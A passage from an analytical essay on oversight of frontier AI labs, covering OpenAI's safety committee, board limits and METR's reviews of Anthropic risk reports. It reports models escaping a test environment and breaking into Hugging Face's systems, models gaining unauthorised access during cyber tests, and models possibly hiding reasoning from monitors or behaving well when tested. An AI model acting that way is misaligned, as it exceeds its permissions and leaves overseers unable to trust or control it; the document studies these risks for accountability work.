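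The committee has used its power over releases. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted one. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, he also testified that there had been no pushback. The details of these delays are not public, so it is hard to tell how serious the committee's objections were.

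### Whether the committee can stop internal use

The California agreement gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment" but does not mention internal use. A company that lets its staff or automated agents work with an unreleased model is surely developing or deploying it. On that reading, the committee's right of approval extends to internal use. But the strongest measure named in the agreement is halting a release, which has no effect on a model that OpenAI never plans to release.

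CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a decision keeps a model from customers, but staff can keep using it unless someone makes a separate decision about internal use.

The committee could probably require better monitoring of an internal model, because it has broad power to demand safeguards. Whether it could forbid the use altogether depends on the contract between the nonprofit and the company. Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not published that contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter, because it predates the restructuring and does not describe the committee's new powers.

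An incident in the summer of 2026 seriously tested this oversight. During internal evaluations, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the evaluations. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to end. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the evaluations. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

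OpenAI then placed its investigation under the committee's oversight and brought in external advisers (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the company also deactivated the internal prototype involved and barred researchers from using it. Management could have taken those last two steps without the committee, so they are weak evidence of what the committee can do.

### Google, Meta and xAI

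Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which, like Meta, has a conventional corporate board. Founders hold most of the votes at both companies, so directors who tried to stop an internal project against the founders' wishes could lose their seats. Directors could still ask for the results of management's safety reviews, but AI safety would be one of many subjects they supervise at a very large business.

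Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that is still true, an xAI director who wanted a second opinion on an internal model would have no separate safety team to ask.

### What part-time directors can judge

Outside directors and trustees usually have other jobs. The August Risk Report was 186 pages long, and Mowshowitz found almost all of it new. A conscientious director could read it in a few days, but would need considerable technical knowledge to notice that an important test was missing.

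Few board members and trustees have the technical knowledge to review a safety case. Anthropic has announced that the trustees who have left its Long-Term Benefit Trust include Kanika Bahl, who runs the global health charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. It also recently announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke knows a great deal about how large institutions fail, but that doesn't tell him how a language model behaves when its input looks like a test. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

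In the invented case of the overnight research runs, the monitor missed 12 of 200 harmful commands. A board can reasonably decide whether the company should accept a risk of that size, much as directors of airlines and chemical companies do, but it is poorly placed to know whether the 200 commands resembled anything a capable model would try. If they did not, the directors would be accepting a risk without knowing how large it was.

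Directors also depend on management for most of their information. Even the internal criticism that reaches Anthropic's board and trust comes from people who work for the executives who approved the report. GovAI points out that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. At OpenAI, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can halt a release.

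Divided loyalties are another weakness. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, reports that nine of the OpenAI foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that public benefit status allows directors to pursue the mission alongside profit. It does not require them to choose safety whenever the two conflict. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to choose safety because they hold no shares. But they choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who accepts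 risks on its behalf.

### Better-informed boards

Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. OpenAI, for example, added expertise by appointing Christiano, a specialist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A committee that includes him will probably hear the main objections to a weak safety case, but he is one part-time member and cannot check every claim himself.

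A staff of its own would give the committee more time. The California agreement requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs, including access to employees and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So the committee can probably get engineers if that board, made up mostly of the for-profit company's directors, is willing to insist. The committee would be wise to hire some from outside, since borrowed employees would eventually return to the managers whose work they had criticised.

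Anthropic's trustees could get similar help from the external reviewers they are entitled to request. When METR reviewed part of the February Risk Report, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen of its questions. Trustees could ask to see those answers and to meet the reviewers without executives present. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report. The directors could then use an independent critique when they question management.

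Trustees could also speak regularly with safety staff in private. This would take little effort, and it would help an employee who thinks a monitor misses too much but has no rule violation to report. A trustee could ask about her concerns and then ask the chief executive to respond to them.

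## Review by independent experts

Outside experts can bring technical knowledge that most directors lack, and they don't report to the executives who want to use the model. But the company has to tell them almost everything about how it trained the model and how its staff use it. METR has a long public record of working this way. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published reviews of at least four of Anthropic's risk reports. Each time it agreed that the risk was low, though it often found Anthropic's argument unconvincing.

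### Inside the pilot review

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR began its formal review on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team, and published its review on 28 October. An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in enough detail for another reviewer to copy it.

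METR's team received both the full draft and the version Anthropic planned to publish, so it could check what the company had cut. Anthropic gave the team the draft internal review, the internal evidence on the autonomy threshold, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel and was allowed to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

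METR had also estimated the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It could therefore compare its own results with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.

### The assurance checklist

Outside reviewers cannot discover some of the facts that matter most to a safety case by testing the model. Suppose a company trained its model in a way that made it do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and told nobody. The tests would give reassuring results, and a reviewer who reran them would get the same results.

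METR wrote down the assumptions its assessment relied on and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one, with a short explanation. It had tried such an "assurance checklist" earlier in 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR wrote that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. It also warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

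Anthropic's checklist had ten items. Several were about hidden abilities, such as things the model could do only with tools that METR did not have. Others were about the model's written reasoning, the step-by-step notes it produces before answering. Anthropic's monitors read these notes for signs of trouble, so METR wanted to know whether training had taught the model to make the notes look innocent. In another item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not held back anything else researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be.

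The catch-all is a good idea. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a report can later say it didn't seem relevant, but that is much harder to say if the company has confirmed in writing that nothing essential was missing.

METR also wanted to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, and it asked to interview employees who had not yet read them so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's.

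One interview cannot verify ten answers about training and testing, and probably no single employee knew enough to confirm them all. METR also could not publish the answers, so readers cannot tell which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. The method is still promising, because a company would struggle to keep a false answer consistent across a dozen private interviews with employees who had never seen it.

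### A corrected answer

After reading the full draft and the checklist, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what the company had done about it
- how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the new model than into earlier ones
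- how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

Anthropic supplied evidence on the monitors and the persona. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of bad model behaviour, but decided the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. METR received the estimates of computing power but could not directly verify them. Anthropic said it had received no reports of policy breaches related to sabotage.

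The question about training pressure had the largest effect. Developers train a model partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If the penalties apply to what the model writes while it reasons, the model may learn to leave out its bad ideas but still act on them, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss them. Anthropic had described this pressure as negligible on the checklist. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

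Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone. Training a large model involves many people and many separate exercises, so a company can easily be wrong about what it did. METR knew far less about the training than Anthropic's staff did, but it knew the argument about monitoring depended on this detail, so it asked for more than a short answer.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can itself reveal errors. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then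 widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Grading the pilot claim by claim

METR split the pilot report into claims and graded each one on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It rated a problem minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and critical if it would probably have overturned the conclusion. METR found no critical problems.

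The independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes to catastrophe in the report. But it complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of two of them, sabotaging particular safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. The complaint is fair, because an existing model might be able to tamper with training data if a company took no precautions.

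The report also made three general claims about Opus 4. METR agreed that the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's main objection was that a model may be able to deceive people in simple ways without writing anything down. A driver who sees a police car slows down without thinking it through, and a model might similarly learn from training to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests revealing it. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion.

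Some of the smaller objections show how much a reviewer has to know. Anthropic pointed out that its auditors had found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rare and subtle. Anthropic also treated Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely evidence.

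An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic improved the report between the two versions, but the drop in issues is only a rough measure of that improvement, because some issues in the final list were new and Anthropic had settled some of the earlier ones in conversation. Readers also never saw the six significant issues as METR first wrote them.

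### Opus 4.6 and the value of private answers

The next report was Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March, and this time published a separate review of each. METR (2026) recommends the February review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Publishing separate reviews is better for readers, who can see what the expert thought before the company had a chance to respond.

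The revision did not change METR's overall verdict. In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", and its main disagreement was about the tests of whether the model had bad goals. METR expected that models could recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. The tests had also missed some mild misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, and METR suspected there was more to find.

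METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, grades each claim as before. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. No claim in the pilot had received so low a grade. METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of any upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not expect to catch a dangerous new ability reliably.

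For this review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. These had little influence on METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's answers to its questions seem to have mattered more. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises and that staff had reviewed those by hand. Based on this and other details, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

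Opus 4.6 had done much better than earlier models on a test of completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults, which seems the right response. A reader who had only Anthropic's report would not have known that the result was in doubt.

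METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR did not know about the fourth cybersecurity incident, which involved an early version of the same model in January, because Anthropic found it only in August. The incident happened during a test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But METR might well have wanted to discuss it. In the pilot review, it had urged Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

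### A conclusion without enough support

METR's most critical review, in May 2026, was of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. That section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had some non-public material and could also draw on what it had learned for the sabotage review.

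Most of the problems were in the survey of 16 staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, well before it could fully replace researchers.

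METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released: METR's own tests, and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed those too. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers and asked the company to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

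For both of these reports, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's public release. When thousands of outside programmers and researchers use a model, they quickly notice if it can do something remarkable, and some of them write about it. If a model never leaves the company, the absence of such accounts is no evidence about what it can do. The reviewer then has to rely much more on the company's written argument, and METR found the argument in the February report too weak to rely on alone.

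### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different access for each. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section before Anthropic announced that it would give some METR staff access similar to an employee's. They had access only to the internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing their review. They made minor changes to wording and method in response to the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

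In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized this October review as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic had by then raised its risk estimate, so the claim METR agreed with was less reassuring than the one it had agreed with in the pilot.

The November review dealt with automated research and rested on far more evidence. METR worked on it as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The public account of the study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR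 had found most informative, because Anthropic later removed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But Anthropic had said those models had not crossed the early warning threshold in its policy, and METR thought they plausibly already had.

The disagreement concerns the policy's threshold for AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), under the policy's definition since July, Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress in AI capabilities is running, or is expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

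In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

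Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was well below its threshold. Only someone with the private numbers could see how close it was. This matters because some duties in Anthropic's policy, including external review of a heavily redacted report, apply only if a model is past the threshold.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. From the published findings, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, a stronger view than METR took in its review of the July models. She also noted that Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement is closer to METR's position than the August report was, although it concerns a later date and may have been unrelated to the review.

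### The Google DeepMind case

Experts can also review a safety case without the developer's help. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers published a safety case about scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. They reasoned that a model could scheme successfully only if it could get around oversight unnoticed and reason well about itself and its situation. They built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

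In April 2026, researchers from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce and City St George's, University of London published an outside review of this argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that requires reviewers to trace how each claim depends on the argument and evidence beneath it, and to look for reasons to doubt every step. They found substantial new problems, which affected both the scope of the safety case and how far decision-makers could rely on it.

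Scope problems are especially serious for internal use. A model might fail all sixteen tests when it works alone with a few simple tools. Inside the company, staff might give the same model better tools, let it store notes between sessions, or run hundreds of copies together. The company has to explain in its safety case why the test results still apply in those conditions, or exclude those conditions from its scope.

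The reviewers worked from the public safety case, and they aimed partly to recommend what information developers should give reviewers. A reviewer can't learn from a published paper, for instance, how hard the researchers tried to bring out the model's full ability or how the company's staff use it. METR could ask Anthropic questions like these, and it discovered a wrong answer about training through one of its questions. Careful readers can find gaps in an argument without access to the company, but they usually need some access to find a false statement of fact.

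The Google DeepMind review is useful partly because it takes a safety engineering approach. METR's reviewers judge an argument largely by what they know about models and tests. A safety engineer is more likely to notice that a claim has no supporting argument, even without an opinion on whether it is true.

### What reviewers need to know, and how few do

METR's objections drew on several kinds of knowledge. Their doubt that monitors would catch a deceptive model required an understanding of how training can change what a model writes down. The reviewers needed experience testing models to judge whether more computing power or training would bring out abilities that Anthropic had missed. They also knew from earlier research that people are unreliable at estimating AI's effect on their own work, which undermined the February survey.

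In the invented case of the overnight research runs, a reviewer with this background would ask who wrote the 200 harmful commands and how. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models trained to misbehave, or on real incidents that people had identified, a request few directors would think to make.

Some parts of a risk report require reviewers with more than technical knowledge of models. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but the report also has a section on chemical and biological weapons. To review that section, an expert needs to know what a would-be attacker finds difficult in the laboratory. To judge whether a model could tamper with training data unnoticed, a reviewer needs to understand the company's computer systems, which differ between developers.

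Few groups can do this work, and developers are competing for the same people. METR wrote all the outside reviews of Anthropic's reports described here, and three people wrote the October one. METR had also assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In that study, METR wrote the risk assessment itself instead of commenting on a company's argument.

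This concentration has some advantages, since METR has watched the same arguments develop across several Claude models and could reuse private information from one review in the next. But if METR has a blind spot, it will probably carry it from one developer to another. Even a perfectly independent METR would also have limited staff. The pilot review took more than two months, and Anthropic now issues a Risk Report at least twice a year. If every large developer reported that often and wanted each section reviewed to the pilot's standard, there would almost certainly be too few people to do it.

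Developers could use existing reviewers' time more efficiently. A safety engineer could check the structure of an argument before AI specialists spend weeks on its substance. Developers could also update an assurance checklist between reports, so that reviewers need to ask only about what has changed.

### How much an expert's agreement is worth

In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but readers should draw different conclusions from each. In the pilot, METR questioned the company for two months, then accepted the conclusion and most of the argument. In May it accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument. In October it had only the company's report to work from.

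The grades show more of what an expert thinks than an overall verdict does. METR agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but its "uncertain" grade on whether the model could hide its goals is a warning about future models. Opus 4.6 seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe partly because its capabilities were limited. As models improve, that reason gets weaker, and the safety case has to rely more on the claims METR doubted.

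Agreement also depends on the company's honesty. Anthropic selected much of the material for the pilot, filled in the checklist itself and recruited interview volunteers through its own Slack. METR could not verify the estimates of computing power. The checklist and interviews were good enough to catch an honest mistake about training, but they would probably not have stopped a developer determined to deceive its reviewers. It could have confirmed every item on the checklist and let METR interview only employees who did not know otherwise. Either more interviews, with employees chosen by METR, or direct access to records that the company had not prepared for the review would make such deception riskier.

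It is also unclear what would happen if METR concluded that a risk was high, since none of these reviews has tested that. METR has shown that it will publicly call an argument inadequate, but telling a company to stop using its best model would be harder, and the company would have far more reason to dispute the evidence.

In the pilot review, METR suggested that Anthropic identify which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Reviewers could do the same for their own verdicts. METR came close to this in May, when it named the outside evidence that had persuaded it and admitted that it would probably have disagreed without it. A board that reads such a verdict knows what to ask about the next model, especially if the public will never use that model.

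## Sharing confidential evidence with outside reviewers

METR caught the mistake about training in Anthropic's pilot report because the company let it read internal drafts and question staff in private. Other readers lacked this access and have to rely on what METR could tell them. The agreement between a company and its reviewer matters a good deal because it settles what the reviewer may see, what the company may remove from the published review, and whether the company can block publication.

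### What companies keep back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Safety cases often depend on commercially sensitive information. For example, METR asked whether training had put pressure on a model's written reasoning, which is a question about Anthropic's training methods.

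Until a company repairs a security weakness, a detailed account of it mostly helps people who want to exploit it. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026. An expert on biological weapons may need to read a model's most dangerous answers, which nobody should publish. Logs and transcripts can contain personal data about customers and staff, and an employee who has reported a safety problem may want to stay anonymous.

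Some of this information stays sensitive longer than the rest. A company can usually describe a weakness once it has fixed it, and it can often remove names from a transcript without weakening the evidence. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, while training methods lose their value as rivals catch up. It is harder to decide when training methods can be shared, because the company has an incentive to believe that its rivals haven't caught up yet.

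Even a well-justified redaction can make a conclusion impossible to check. In the invented case of the overnight research runs, suppose the company publishes its monitor's score but removes the description of the twelve harmful commands the monitor missed, because the description would show people how to evade it. Every sentence in the public version would be true, but readers could not tell whether the twelve commands were unrelated slips or all attempts to tamper with the training of the next model, which is one of the harms the company claims to rule out in its safety case.

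### From a veto to free publication

Under the most restrictive terms, a reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement and the company can forbid publication. Anthropic had this power over METR's October review of its misalignment section. Earlier agreements also required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. Even if a company never uses its veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked a harsher review.

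Under an arrangement that gives the company somewhat less control, it can remove passages, but the reviewer is allowed to say that it did. METR worked on these terms for both of its November publications about Anthropic, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers then at least know when something is missing. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company.

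Reviewers have the most freedom when they can publish without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement with its embedded METR team comes closest to this, since Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require only narrow redactions. OpenAI's embedded assessors have slightly less freedom because OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication.

No developer appears to have given outside reviewers deep access without keeping some power to redact what they publish. Reviewers who accept no confidential information can publish without such redactions. For example, METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case relied on public documents. But reviewers working this way cannot examine models that a company keeps in-house.

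### Four companies and a silent exit

METR worked under more complicated terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly AI was progressing.

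METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy and not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the final report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the release of some of its information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public finding out.

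Every company in METR's published report had a chance to read METR's view of it and withdraw. If METR had privately told one company that the company's agents could easily get past its monitoring, that company could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen a report on three companies with no sign of a fourth. The option to withdraw doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes them a poor guide to companies that might have used it.

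Letting companies withdraw from METR's pilot without public notice was probably a reasonable concession to get four competitors to try something with no established template. It would be much harder to justify in a regular assessment, when companies know what they are agreeing to. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Naming the participants at the start would be an easy improvement, because everyone could then see if one dropped out.

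### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems, documents and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The six could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them hardware and a place to work.

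An outside reviewer who has never seen a company's internal records may not know that an important one exists, but an embedded evaluator can come across it while looking for something else or hear about it from a colleague.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. It gives its evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Those limits may be sensible for a narrow job, but a biosecurity expert's doubts about an internal model could matter as much as METR's, and readers may hear less about them.

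OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI had supported outside testing of early model versions since GPT-4, but mostly to measure particular capabilities before a launch.

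With four assessors, OpenAI is less likely to miss a problem because one group overlooked it. The agreed scopes could still leave some issues unreviewed, and no assessor would necessarily be responsible for the whole safety case. A delayed review could also matter more for internal use than for a product, because the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the review. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published terms for embedded evaluators.

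### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, involved both unusually deep access and heavy redaction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team.

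Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores, training figures, the computing power used in each area, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that this exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

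METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its team was not unanimous.

Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many test results into one score. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

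The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. A reader with only the test scores could therefore reasonably believe that the rate of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

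Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

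Anthropic's redaction of the bottleneck analysis is a serious loss, because a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz regrets the redaction. By his summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

He also thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure about it. So the redacted passages probably contain material that competent people would disagree about, rather than one decisive number, and for now only people at METR and Anthropic can debate it.

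Readers also can't fully check METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to the acceleration. METR guessed about 80% and called this substantially uncertain. Readers can't see some of the evidence it used to weigh AI against other explanations, such as hiring, which one Anthropic researcher thought was probably the biggest factor. They do learn about some informal Slack polls, in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

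Even so, the public version included scores for unreleased models, dated by when most employees could use them, which outsiders could not have worked out for themselves. These scores made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who had followed only public releases could have argued that Mythos was a jump and that nothing else had changed. This is a good reason to prefer a redacted assessment to none.

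### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Readers can see where a document has been redacted, but they can't tell from a reassuring summary that anything is missing. In August, Anthropic made a statement about the speed-up in its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as the company's belief that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. Those investors had no way to know that the private version of the statement was less definite.

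The private figure of 1.97 comes from Brinsa's account, but METR's own summary supports the most important point for Anthropic's policy, which is that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. One indicator just below two does not prove that they had, but it also does not justify letting readers think the threshold was far off.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends that outsiders focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Its example is a developer whose model falls just below a dangerous level of ability at autonomous AI research. But outsiders can follow this advice only if they know which results are close. Reviewers should therefore insist on the right to publish how far a model is from a threshold, even when the company redacts the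 underlying measurements, since rivals would learn very little from the distance alone.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR stated at the start of the *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers some reassurance, because METR knew what the companies had removed and thought its conclusions were still supported without it.

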